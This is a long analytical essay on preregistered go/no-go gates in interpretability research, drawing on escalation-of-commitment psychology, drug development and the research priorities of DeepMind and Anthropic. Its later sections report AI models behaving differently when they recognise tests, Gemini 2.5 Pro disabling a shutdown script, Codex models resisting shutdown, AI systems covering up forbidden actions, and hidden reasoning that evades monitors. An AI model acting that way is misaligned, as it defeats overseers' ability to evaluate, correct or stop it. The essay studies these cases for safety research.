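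The third would catch code that ignores the null comparison, as Pinto's code did. The team should also enter a missing value, because a carelessly written program could treat it as a pass. In Xun's test with the detector, one significance test returned no number because steering hadn't changed any answers.

### Results that are neither a pass nor a fail

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Shalev Merin, 2026) tested whether language models use intermediate values that they never write down. One test replaces the part of the activations that seems to hold such a value with the same part from another prompt. The value counts as used if this changes the answer at least 10 percentage points more often than a random replacement does, and the interval for that difference is above zero. It counts as unused if the upper end of the interval is below 2 points. Anything in between is "unclear", and a test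 whose own control fails is "unscorable".

These labels affected what the paper could conclude. In one experiment, replacing the model's whole state at several positions produced the other prompt's answer in 8% of cases. This was above zero but below the bar, so Shalev Merin recorded it as unclear instead of reporting a small effect. In another, a model scored 0.78 on an accuracy check that required 0.80, so the result was unscorable. Shalev Merin replaced the model and disclosed making the change after seeing the score.

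Shalev Merin also had a test that failed its positive control. The replacement test passed two new controls before it was used on the main question, but these controls came in the wrong order, after the main experiments had already failed to find any value in use. They did show that the test could detect a value in use, so the earlier negative results weren't simply due to an insensitive test.

*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) applied a frozen gate to two candidate blocks in a model that accepts images, and both failed. The paper lists the later causal experiments as not run because the gate was not met, so readers won't mistake them for negative results. The interventions also corrected no wrong answers, but the gate hadn't required them to. The paper reports this result without adding it to the gate's criteria afterward, even though doing so would have strengthened the verdict.

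Some teams also plan what happens to a claim that fails a test. In *Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026), a failed criterion suspends the claim and triggers a fixed set of diagnostic tests. The researchers may then define a new measurement, but they have to freeze its thresholds before collecting new data. They used this procedure once. In *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), the researchers kept the full text of every version of their plan. After one early test, they added a rule for later experiments and left the earlier verdict unchanged.

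Other 2026 papers simply report that they missed their gates. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, predicted a negative correlation across 50 families of words and found a positive one of about 0.41. The researchers had committed to publishing the result either way, and say they didn't try other models, layers or metrics in search of a pass. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists each criterion beside its result. One criterion required that fewer than 10% of certain interventions change which features the autoencoder selects, but 74% to 89% did.

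### More flattering metrics and a deleted clause

Two studies of language models' outward behavior show what can happen to a gate when the results are disappointing. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a language model as a judge that ranks ten candidates. They sent it 100 requests and repeated the identical requests at least a day later. They required the full ranking to match in at least 99% of cases, but it matched in 78%.

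The same responses scored much better on other measures. The top candidate was the same in 95% of cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings matched. Zhu and Zhang had ruled out switching metrics in advance, so they reported these figures but still counted the result as a failure.

They also concluded that their gate had been unreachable. Nobody had measured how stable the rankings were before setting the threshold, and a single swap between neighbors made a ranking of ten count as a mismatch. They estimated that a pilot with about 2% of the study's calls would have revealed this. They were right to keep the verdict, but that doesn't justify a threshold that didn't suit the instrument.

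Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, studied how an early mistake spreads through a chain of AI agents. They set a kill rule, a set of conditions under which they would abandon their main claim. Before running any statistical tests, they deleted one of its clauses because, they said, it duplicated another test and was poorly defined. But they already had the main results for all four models, so they could have guessed which clauses were likely to count against their claim.

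On the same day, Bu and colleagues dropped a target that their results had missed. It required the repaired chain to recover at least 90% of its normal accuracy on three of four models, and only one had done so. They replaced it with a gain of at least 0.20. This comes close to changing the target to fit the results, though they also withdrew the stronger claim and still reported missing the 90% target. They list eight dated deviations and decline to call the study preregistered.

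They also simulated the kill rule to see if it could have fired. If the repair had no effect, the rule's first clause would have fired 99.9% of the time. This check is useful for any gate and needs no new experiments, but it can't show that the researchers would have kept the rule if the results had been worse.

### Can anyone else check the dates?

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) points out that a hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the hash, but not when they computed it. To show that a plan came before the data, researchers need a date they couldn't have made up.

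Many studies rely on git, a tool that stores successive versions of files and dates each one. Agarwal and colleagues locked the pass marks for their sign-error study this way. But the date normally comes from the researcher's own computer, and the researcher can set it to anything. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) says that its freeze time appears only in a private repository. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) says that "pre-registered" means local files with local time stamps. *Layered Mutability* (2026) asks readers to treat its registration as the authors' own assertion until they deposit the records in an archive. Xun released the log and the hashes but doesn't mention an outside time stamp.

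There are better ways to show that a plan was set in advance, and they take little effort. Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, ran a randomized experiment on how language models turn written theories into programs. The plan fixed which claims each outcome would allow. On August 4, 2026, Panossian obtained a signed time stamp for the plan from an outside service and three more from OpenTimestamps, a public system. Panossian then assigned the experimental conditions using a random number that a US government agency published after the plan was sealed, so nobody could have fitted the plan to the number. The experiment failed its criteria by a wide margin, and Panossian reported that.

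An interpretability team could use the same kind of public random number to choose its held-out prompts. It could still cheat by sealing several plans and publishing only the one that worked. A public registry makes this harder because others can see how many plans the team has registered.

### How much can these studies show?

Xun, Pinto and Shalev Merin each published alone. They could choose their own thresholds, and no independent colleague decided whether their methods passed. Some choices look arbitrary, such as Xun's similarity threshold of 0.7. In Pinto's project, an autonomous AI system wrote the registrations, ran the experiments and scored the results, while Pinto chose the questions and reviewed the work. Frozen rules are more useful in this arrangement because a person can check them afterward, but the same system wrote the gates and judged the results.

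The interpretability studies used open models or very small ones, because researchers need access to the activations. A large company under pressure to release a product might treat a failed gate differently from someone working alone with $205 at stake.

The share of predictions that pass is not a good measure of rigor either. Of the 14 frozen predictions in the original study of *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, 7 passed, 4 failed and 3 had mixed results. In the sign-error study, 23 of 29 passed. The difference could reflect better science or safer predictions. We also can't tell from published studies how many teams froze a gate, failed it and never wrote a paper.

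The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody ran the same project without gates for comparison. Xun believes that the frozen rules prevented several tempting moves, including changing the detector's threshold and running B7 anyway. This is plausible, but someone willing to set in advance what happens if a gate fails may also be unusually willing to report a failure.

Researchers could test fairly easily whether the gates make a difference by giving the same steering data to two groups of analysts. One group would commit to thresholds and claims before opening the files, while the other would analyze the data freely. If the second group reported success more often on data where the true effect was known to be zero, that would be direct evidence that the gates had made a difference.

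## Do people stop when a gate tells them to?

Xun and Pinto both canceled experiments when their gates came out no-go, but each worked alone and had little to lose by stopping. Managers with budgets, staff and reputations at stake often keep going. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in something, or investing more, despite evidence that it is failing.

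### Staw's experiment and its replications

In the best-known experiment, *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played the financial officer of a company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10 million to give to one of two divisions. Half the students chose the division themselves, and the other half read that someone else had chosen it. All of them saw five years of results, in which either the chosen division had recovered and the other had declined, or the reverse. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

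Students who had chosen a failing division gave it about $13 million on average, while those who had inherited the same division gave it a little over $9 million. Giving a struggling division more money can be reasonable, since it may need the money more, but both groups had the same figures, so need can't explain the difference of nearly $4 million. Staw argued that people invest more to prove that their first decision was right.

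A simpler explanation is that students who chose a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited it would have picked the other. *Preference-based escalation* (Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey, 2009) tested this in two experiments. People who had made the first decision did favor the chosen option more strongly. But people who favored that option without having made the decision reinvested about as much, and responsibility had no further effect once preferences were taken into account.

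Other researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people had chosen the failing division, and found that participants either cut its funding or split the money about equally. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated the experiment with 365 Polish speakers. Participants gave somewhat more to whichever division had done well, and it made no detectable difference who had chosen it. However, the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their first choice in writing, which might matter if escalation comes from a need to defend oneself.

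*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's result. Białek and colleagues also list earlier attempts with conflicting results, including one in which German participants escalated and Chinese participants didn't. The effect of personal responsibility is therefore too unreliable to build a policy on. People may still persist with failing projects for other reasons.

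### Why early optimism lasts

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, looked for those reasons in an experiment on product launches. They varied how involved managers were in the decision to launch, how promising the product looked at first, and how badly it then sold. They also measured what the managers believed before and after the bad news, and modeled each later belief, such as an estimate of market share, as

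later belief = a × new evidence + b × earlier belief about the same thing + c × earlier opinion of the whole project

The first two terms are reasonable, because a sensible manager combines new evidence with what was already known and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. But c should be zero, because a high opinion of the project isn't evidence about its market share. A positive c means that managers are letting their original enthusiasm affect how they interpret the new evidence.

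This misuse of early positive beliefs was the main cause of escalation, and managers showed it even when they hadn't been involved in the launch decision. In the running example, the team can reasonably use its probe's earlier score of 0.85 to estimate the next one, but its general enthusiasm for steering shouldn't affect how it reads a flip rate of 4%.

Stopping may be especially hard when a method is new. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone asked managers to make a go/no-go decision at each stage of an imaginary project. Managers were more committed to innovative products than to incremental ones, and often kept funding the innovative ones as they failed. Most interpretability methods are new, and a researcher who has spent a year on one has probably told many people it is promising, which could make it harder to abandon.

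Other people also reward persistence. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) reports three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants, in which people who escalated their commitment were trusted more. In a related set of experiments, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment. A gate might help because a researcher who stops under a published rule is keeping a commitment, and colleagues may judge that more kindly than a change of mind.

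### Which remedies work?

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, compared several ways of getting people to stop. Three of them reduced commitment to a losing choice:

- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if results fell short
- making a bad outcome less threatening to the person who made the decision
- judging people on how they made the decision instead of on how it turned out

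Judging people on the outcome tended to make them escalate more. However, when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues closely repeated the accountability part of the experiment in 2021, they found no effect. They also found none in a second attempt with more participants and a stronger form of accountability. They didn't retest minimum targets, which are the closest of the methods in the original experiment to a go/no-go gate, so the evidence for those still comes mostly from that experiment.

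In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) ran experiments with senior executives, who showed a strong bias toward keeping failing products. The researchers tested five decision aids, and none removed the bias completely. Giving the executives better information did little, and so did having them write their own stopping rule at launch. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked much better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still.

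Self-written rules were among the aids that barely helped, which is awkward for an interpretability team that writes its own gates. The result doesn't quite contradict Simonson and Staw, since a target can work in one setting and fail in another, but it is a reason not to rely on good intentions. A team might follow a dated public plan more reliably than a rule written during an experiment, because outsiders can see if the team breaks the plan. Still, it seems safer for someone else to set the threshold, or at least approve it.

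Changing the decision maker had less effect in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, 1989). In the study, 123 employees of an engineering firm considered a realistic case from their own company. A division had spent $60,000 of a $100,000 budget trying to win a customer who now seemed likely to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 would give a 20% chance of recovering everything and an 80% chance of losing the full $100,000. The expected loss from continuing was therefore $80,000 (0.8 × $100,000), compared with a certain loss of $60,000 from stopping.

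Some participants read that they had approved the spending, and others that their predecessor had. Some also read that the decision showed good judgment, and others that it showed poor judgment. The table shows how many chose to continue.

| | Told the decision showed poor judgment | Told it showed good judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the spending themselves | 9 of 29 (31%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
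| Inherited it from a predecessor | 15 of 30 (50%) | 11 of 28 (39%) |

Across all rows, 50% of the people responsible for the spending continued it, compared with 45% of those who inherited it. Replacing the decision maker would have made almost no difference on average. It would have helped where the first manager had been praised, but done harm where they had been criticized.

Reassuring people that they had shown good judgment made them more likely to continue, whereas Simonson and Staw later found the opposite effect when they made failure less threatening. Dunegan and colleagues suggest that reassurance made continuing seem less risky. But they also worded the options differently, so that one group could "save" $40,000 while the other had to "accept a loss" of $60,000. The study can't separate the effect of praise from the effect of wording. It doesn't justify scolding researchers whose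 experiments fail, particularly since fear of blame could lead them to hide the results.

A more serious limitation of all these experiments is that they tested only whether people would abandon a project that ought to be abandoned, so a remedy that made people abandon everything would have scored perfectly. They therefore provide some evidence on how to reduce false gos, but almost none on false stops. A better experiment would mix failing projects with sound ones that had a bad first year, and count both kinds of error.

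### Drug companies

Drug companies provide a real-world test, with far more money involved. Peck and colleagues (2015), in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?*, blame organizational and human barriers for the industry's slowness to stop. One barrier is that companies reward people for moving a drug to the next phase, when they should reward finding out whether it works. A project leader who gets a bonus when a drug enters phase 2 has little reason to look hard for evidence against it in phase 1.

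The results are also often open to interpretation. Pharmaceutical Executive, a trade magazine, describes drug research as more art than science, with results that are at times contradictory. A hopeful team can usually interpret mixed data as support for continuing. This is a reason to choose the measurement beforehand, but it also suggests that a numerical threshold won't settle every case.

AstraZeneca is the most cited example of a company that became stricter. In 2011, it began to base decisions on five criteria, which were whether a drug had the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (Morgan et al., 2018) reports that the share of drug candidates that made it through phase 3 rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016.

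The improvement was large, but it doesn't show that tighter decision criteria caused it. AstraZeneca also changed how it validated targets, optimized molecules, modeled doses and tested safety. Those changes could have produced better drug candidates even if managers had kept making decisions as before. The company had also started below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. And the people who reported the improvement worked for AstraZeneca.

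A success rate is also an incomplete measure of a gate. Suppose that 100 candidates enter testing and 4 succeed. If stricter criteria removed 79 of the failures before testing, 4 of the remaining 21 would succeed, or 19%. The company would save a great deal of money but produce no more drugs than before. It could reach a similar rate by keeping only 10 candidates, of which 2 succeed, but it would lose half of its good drugs. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how many drugs succeeded in total and what happened to the ones the company dropped.

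Interpretability has the same problem. If a laboratory reports that most of the methods that pass its reading gate go on to steer successfully, the gate may still be rejecting many methods that would have worked. The laboratory could find out by running a few steering pilots on methods that narrowly failed. An interpretability team could do this in an afternoon, although the equivalent test would be expensive and sometimes unethical for a drug company.

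### A funder that can rewrite the gates

ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, manages its projects much more actively than most public funders. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) is a study of how the agency changes and ends them. Its program directors can revise a project's milestones, budget and schedule while the work is under way, so they have many options short of shutting it down.

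This flexibility makes the agency hard to use as evidence for fixed gates. If a director replaces a milestone that a project was about to miss, the project may pass the new one and look like a success on record. The director may have been right to replace it, because early results could have shown that the original milestone measured the wrong thing. Outsiders may not be able to tell a sensible correction from a rescue unless the agency records why it made the change and who proposed it.

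ARPA-E also has no comparable set of projects that ran without active management. Its experience shows that a public funder can stop projects partway through, but not how many more good technologies result.

The agency could offer some evidence about who should decide, though. Program directors typically serve for about three years, so some inherit projects that a predecessor chose. If directors end inherited projects more often than their own, at the same level of reported progress, that would be evidence from outside the laboratory for the finding by Boulding and colleagues. The test would be imperfect because inherited projects are older and may differ in other ways.

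### Pilot trials

Medical pilot trials are probably the closest match to an interpretability team's gates. Researchers often run a small trial to find out whether a large one is feasible. They set progression criteria, which are the conditions for going ahead, such as recruiting a certain number of patients per month or keeping 80% of them to the end. The same researchers usually write the criteria, run the pilot and then decide whether to apply for funding for the full trial.

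Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Progression from external pilot to definitive randomised controlled trial*, reviewed 160 publications that reported criteria for moving from a pilot to a full trial. Of these, 123 were plans and 37 were completed pilots. Only 44 explained why the criteria were chosen, and only 12 said who had set them.

Of the 37 completed pilots, 17 strictly met all their criteria, but 30 reported plans to go on to a full trial. So at least 13 of the 20 that missed one or more criteria still reported such plans.

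This is less bad than it sounds, because feasibility problems are often fixable, unlike a useless treatment. If a pilot recruits too slowly, the researchers can add hospitals or relax the entry rules, and many plans allow for a middle zone in which a trial may go ahead with changes. A steering method that flips 4% of cases is like the useless treatment, and adding more prompts won't help. The pilots' researchers had also only stated an intention to go ahead, and they still had to persuade a funder, which could apply its own gate.

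The sample also left out pilots that reported no criteria, so it can't show how common those are, and researchers may be less likely to publish a pilot that led nowhere. Both gaps probably make the practice look better than it is. At a minimum, the figures show that missing a written criterion doesn't always have consequences, much as registering an outcome doesn't always stop researchers from switching it.

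### Gates that never stop anything

Cooper complained in a 2008 article that many companies had adopted the meetings and paperwork of his stage-gate system but were unwilling to kill projects. In such a company, a project that passes the first gate is almost sure to reach the market. Cooper compares it to an express train that slows down at stations but never stops. Some other gates are hollow because managers say "go" without assigning people or money. The project then continues on paper, and the company spreads its resources across too many projects.

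Outsiders can check for a gate without teeth by counting how often it stops anything. Take the gate from the earlier calculation, which passes 90% of sound methods and 5% of bad ones. Even if nine out of ten methods that reach it are sound, it should pass only

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.815

or about 82% of them. The chance that 20 methods in a row would all pass is 0.815²⁰, or about 2%. A laboratory with that record either has exceptionally good methods or isn't applying its gate. It may also be choosing thresholds that it already knows it can meet.

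A high count of stopped projects is harder to interpret than a low one, because the gate could be strict and accurate or could be stopping projects at random. The count is therefore useful mainly for catching gates that have no effect.

One way to make a gate more effective is to have compute approval for the steering runs expire there, so that someone must show the method passed before work continues. If the compute is already approved, work continues unless someone speaks up and disappoints colleagues. The 1938 US drug law also made proceeding the default. For a small experiment, the administrative work of renewing approval may outweigh the savings, so a team might reserve expiring approval for the gate before its most expensive stage.

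### Who should decide?

In the experiment by Boulding and colleagues, executives did best when someone new made the decision, but a new decision maker may not help if that person already favors the project. *Vicarious entrapment* adds that people who feel a psychological connection to the first decision maker may keep investing in that person's failing project, even at their own expense.

In the running example, the plan names a colleague who didn't build the probe as the decider. This may help very little if the colleague has sat through three months of enthusiastic lab meetings or is a close friend of the person who built it. Someone from another group would be better. The decider should also see the registered threshold, the result and the controls, and write down a verdict, before hearing the team's case for continuing. The team can still argue afterward, but everyone will be able to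 see whether the argument changed the verdict.

Outsiders have biases too. *The Role of Departmental Thought Worlds in Shaping Escalation of Commitment* found that marketing and R&D managers differ in how they escalate, and that the difference depends on the type of project. Bringing in someone from another department could therefore help or hurt. A colleague who would get the team's computing time if the project ended has a reason to stop it. Someone unfamiliar with the method could miss a broken instrument, such as a detector that never fired, and record a no-go for a method that nobody had tested.

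It therefore makes sense to split the work. The people who know the method can check that the controls passed before they see the main result, and the outsider can then compare that result with the threshold. Two small teams could do this for each other with almost no extra work. For a decision to release a model, where a false go harms people outside the company, such an arrangement between neighboring teams would be far too weak.

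Managers in these experiments mostly spent a few minutes reading about an imaginary project. Researchers who have put years into real work are probably more likely to persist than the experiments suggest. But a researcher who stops after a clean negative result has learned something and may be able to publish it, whereas a product manager who cancels a launch has usually just lost money. An interpretability team can also rerun a disputed test within days, which a drug company can't. The team should find it easier to obey a gate than most people in these studies did, if its members can report a failed method without damaging their careers.

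## How have laboratories and funders decided which interpretability work to continue?

Large laboratories also cut back interpretability work, and Google DeepMind did so without a gate. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, published negative results in March 2025, and gave the method lower priority. The research on escalation suggests this decision should have been difficult, because the people making it had chosen the method themselves. The team's December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explains what changed their minds and why that took so long.

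### A score with no pass mark

The team had hoped that sparse autoencoders would turn any activation into a list of features that people could understand. To measure progress, it looked at how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt the original activations for a given number of active features. Researchers often replace a layer's activations with the rebuilt version, see how much worse the model gets at predicting text, and compare the damage with that from setting the activations to zero:

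loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rebuilt) / (L_zero − L_original)

Each L is the model's average prediction error. Suppose the error is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the rebuilt activations and 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The score is then (10.0 − 2.4)/(10.0 − 2.0) = 95%, which sounds as if the autoencoder has captured nearly everything.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, measured the damage in training compute instead. Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, agreed that this seemed true but said the conversion was hard to do well. He added, "I think we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality."

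The team could therefore see its score improve with each new design without knowing what score would be good enough. It could have set a gate at 95% or 99%, but it still would not have known whether autoencoders that passed were useful for anything. By its own account, the team learned little about its main question in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to the method.

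The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few understandable features would work better than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. Results were also poor on unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). In at least one study, however, autoencoders seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse on English-only data.

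The post gives no threshold set in advance. The team predicted the direction of the classifier result but didn't specify a margin or tie the prediction to a decision about the program. It judged that autoencoders weren't useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them, which is a comparison with other uses of researchers' time. This is a sensible way to decide funding, but another team with the same results could have decided to continue.

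A gate might have ended the work sooner. For example, the team could have given itself three months to show that autoencoder classifiers beat ordinary probes by 0.02 AUROC on three of five unfamiliar datasets. But this would have tested only one use of autoencoders. The same autoencoders also helped researchers find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as features that track whether a model knows facts about a person or place. If failing the classification gate had ended all work on autoencoders, it would have wrongly stopped their use for discovery. The team still recommends autoencoders for exploring a model, but advises against them when researchers already know what they want to study.

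### The running example, done for real

The post's main example resembles what the test-awareness team wants to do. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%.

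The best steering direction came from a single contrasting pair of prompts. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, although the DeepMind team says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that the autoencoders would make this kind of steering easier. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the same change of research approach, Nanda (2025) also used this case to argue for testing methods on concrete tasks.

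The result was useful, but it also shows how easily a steering gate could go wrong. Several directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it more likely to blackmail anyone in the test scenarios. A team that chose a direction after seeing the results could pick the one that produced the most misbehavior, then report that the model had been hiding it. Google DeepMind therefore recommends choosing a direction by how well it suppresses awareness of being tested, and using the misalignment rate only as the outcome. In a registered plan, the team would make this choice on discovery data before measuring misalignment.

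Even then, a direction meant to represent "this is not a test" could partly represent misbehavior, in which case steering would cause the misbehavior it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts this happened with Sonnet 4.5 but says researchers should check for it.

### Time limits at Google DeepMind

The post proposes a different way to run interpretability projects. A team picks a goal, called a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. It also picks a proxy task whose results it can measure on today's models, such as suppressing evaluation awareness in one of them. The proxy is good if success on it would convince the team that they had made progress toward the North Star.

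Some projects begin with curiosity instead. For these, the DeepMind team sets a time limit, aiming for two weeks. When the time is up, the researchers look for a proxy task that their findings can help with, and drop the project if they can't find one. They may extend the time once, with another limit, ideally after talking to someone outside the project.

This gives a project a deadline, a plan for what happens if it fails and perhaps an outside opinion, but no measurement or threshold. The post explicitly allows researchers to choose the task after they have their findings. That makes a worthless finding more likely to pass by luck, as with the 480 combinations of layer, strength and metric.

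The post addresses this problem in one of its own examples. Researchers using autoencoders to study false answers found features that seemed to show whether a model recognized a name. Steering with those features made the model invent answers or refuse easy questions. The DeepMind team concedes that there are many ways to find a direction that changes how often a model says "I don't know," but it finds this result convincing because the search that found the features did not refer to refusals. That is a good reason to take the finding seriously, but a new prediction tested on fresh prompts would be stronger evidence. The post's simplest form of validation is to predict that a certain intervention will have a certain effect, and a team could add a number and a date to that prediction in a few minutes.

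The time limit is also not strict. The main text says not to extend it more than once, but an appendix says readers can treat it as a check-in after two weeks and continue if they still have ideas or see signs of progress. Researchers who like their project nearly always have more ideas, so few projects would end under the appendix's rule.

Lindsey's team works with even looser rules. According to the post, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. In one project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a model's assistant persona is before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. A strict two-week limit might have ended that project. The DeepMind team accepts the exception because Lindsey's team has early access to new models, where there is plenty to find, and good judgment about what to pursue.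 Early access is easy to check, but good judgment is hard to use as a rule because researchers who lack it rarely know it.

The preference for simple methods would be the easiest part of the approach to turn into a gate. The DeepMind team first tries prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, probes and basic steering, and develops something more complicated only when those fail. It followed this order when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script in a test so that it could finish a set of math problems. The written reasoning suggested the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they stopped there and avoided a laborious study of its activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, since researchers at Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models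 occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

### Anthropic's goal for 2027

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The essay doesn't define "reliably" or "most", list the problems, or name anyone to judge the result. The deadline is also ambiguous, because "by 2027" could mean the start or end of that year.

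In the same essay, Amodei says he would bet strongly that interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, a true "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. This forecast and the 2027 goal may describe different levels of ambition, but without definitions it's hard to tell them apart, so the company could point to the later date if it misses the 2027 goal.

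In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year. The team had mainly tried to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into understandable parts. It now focuses more on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on how models think at other levels of description.

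One reason is that new models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning, they need tools that inspect its activations. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Interpretability can help investigators find out what the model was representing when it acted.

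The old program's results also influenced the decision. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was working better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this translation with two copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation match the original. The training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions, so the researchers had to check them in other ways. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model registered that it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods corroborated this. AI agents that used the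 tool also did better than baselines at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. This is the closest thing to a progress report on Amodei's goal, and it suggests that the tools are still some way from the reliability the goal requires.

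### Goalpost moving or learning?

Lindsey's update changes what the team works on but doesn't lower the standard for detecting most model problems. The change may bring the team closer to detecting them, because a tool can detect a problem even if no one can fully explain the model.

The stronger case for goalpost moving concerns the older aim of full understanding, which the team replaced with an easier aim after it had proved difficult. But the team announced and explained the change, and at least two of its reasons come from events outside the program. Models did start to reason less openly, and the incidents did happen. The change looks mostly like learning, but nobody can be more definite because the old program never stated at what point it would have failed.

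Amodei's goal could still become a gate, since it hasn't expired. A version that outsiders could check might read as follows, with invented numbers:

- An outside group prepares 80 models. It plants a hidden problem in 40 of them, drawn from a published list that includes deception, sabotage and secret loyalties, and leaves the other 40 alone.
- Auditors who don't know which models are which examine them using interpretability tools. They must find the right problem in at least 26 of the 40 and raise a false alarm on no more than 4 of the others.
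- A second group of auditors examines the same models without access to activations, and the first group must find at least 6 more problems than the second.
- The test takes place by December 31, 2027. If the tools fail, Anthropic doesn't use their results as evidence that a model is safe to release until they pass on a new set.

The threshold of 26 out of 40 is based on the word "most". Tools that could find only half of such problems would reach it about 4% of the time, while tools that could find 70% would reach it about 81% of the time. Someone who took "reliably" to mean 95% would need a much higher threshold, and that kind of disagreement is best settled before the test.

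The third condition is the easiest for a company to leave out. Anthropic has run an exercise in which one team planted a problem in a model and several others looked for it. Multiple teams succeeded, but Amodei says only that some of them made productive use of interpretability tools. Google DeepMind points out that investigators in a similar exercise received a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good search tool might have been enough to solve parts of it. Planted problems may also be easier to find than ones that arise naturally.

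In February 2026, Anthropic set a safety goal, with a target date, of using interpretability to get "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) record that it retired the wider goal that October. Anthropic reported that interpretability evidence appears in all its recent system cards, but did not say how much the evidence added.

### Did the laboratories stop too soon?

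DeepMind and Anthropic both moved away from trying to explain models completely at around the same time. In September 2025, the podcast host Wiblin introduced an interview with DeepMind's Nanda by saying that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. Agreement between two leading teams is some evidence that they were right. It would be stronger evidence if they had reached their conclusions separately, but Anthropic's Lindsey commented on drafts of the DeepMind post, which uses his team's work as its main example.

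In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the outlook is much better than many researchers had feared. The field turned to sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers concluded that networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, and that a second network would have to separate them.

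Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to design flaws in InceptionV1 and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret at first, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata also reports being able to understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters.

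If this is right, DeepMind was correct to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, since they solved a problem that networks mostly don't have. But its doubts about reverse-engineering would be partly mistaken, because they rested on the difficulty of untangling networks. DeepMind would have judged a whole line of research by the failure of one method. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the field's success. Understanding most neurons one by one would also fall far short of predicting what a model will do.

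A laboratory can guard against this kind of false stop by writing down what would make it reopen a line of work. The DeepMind team comes close to doing this. It says it would welcome a complex method from ambitious reverse-engineering if the method verifiably worked on an important task, but it didn't name the task or the score it would require.

### TrojAI and independent testing

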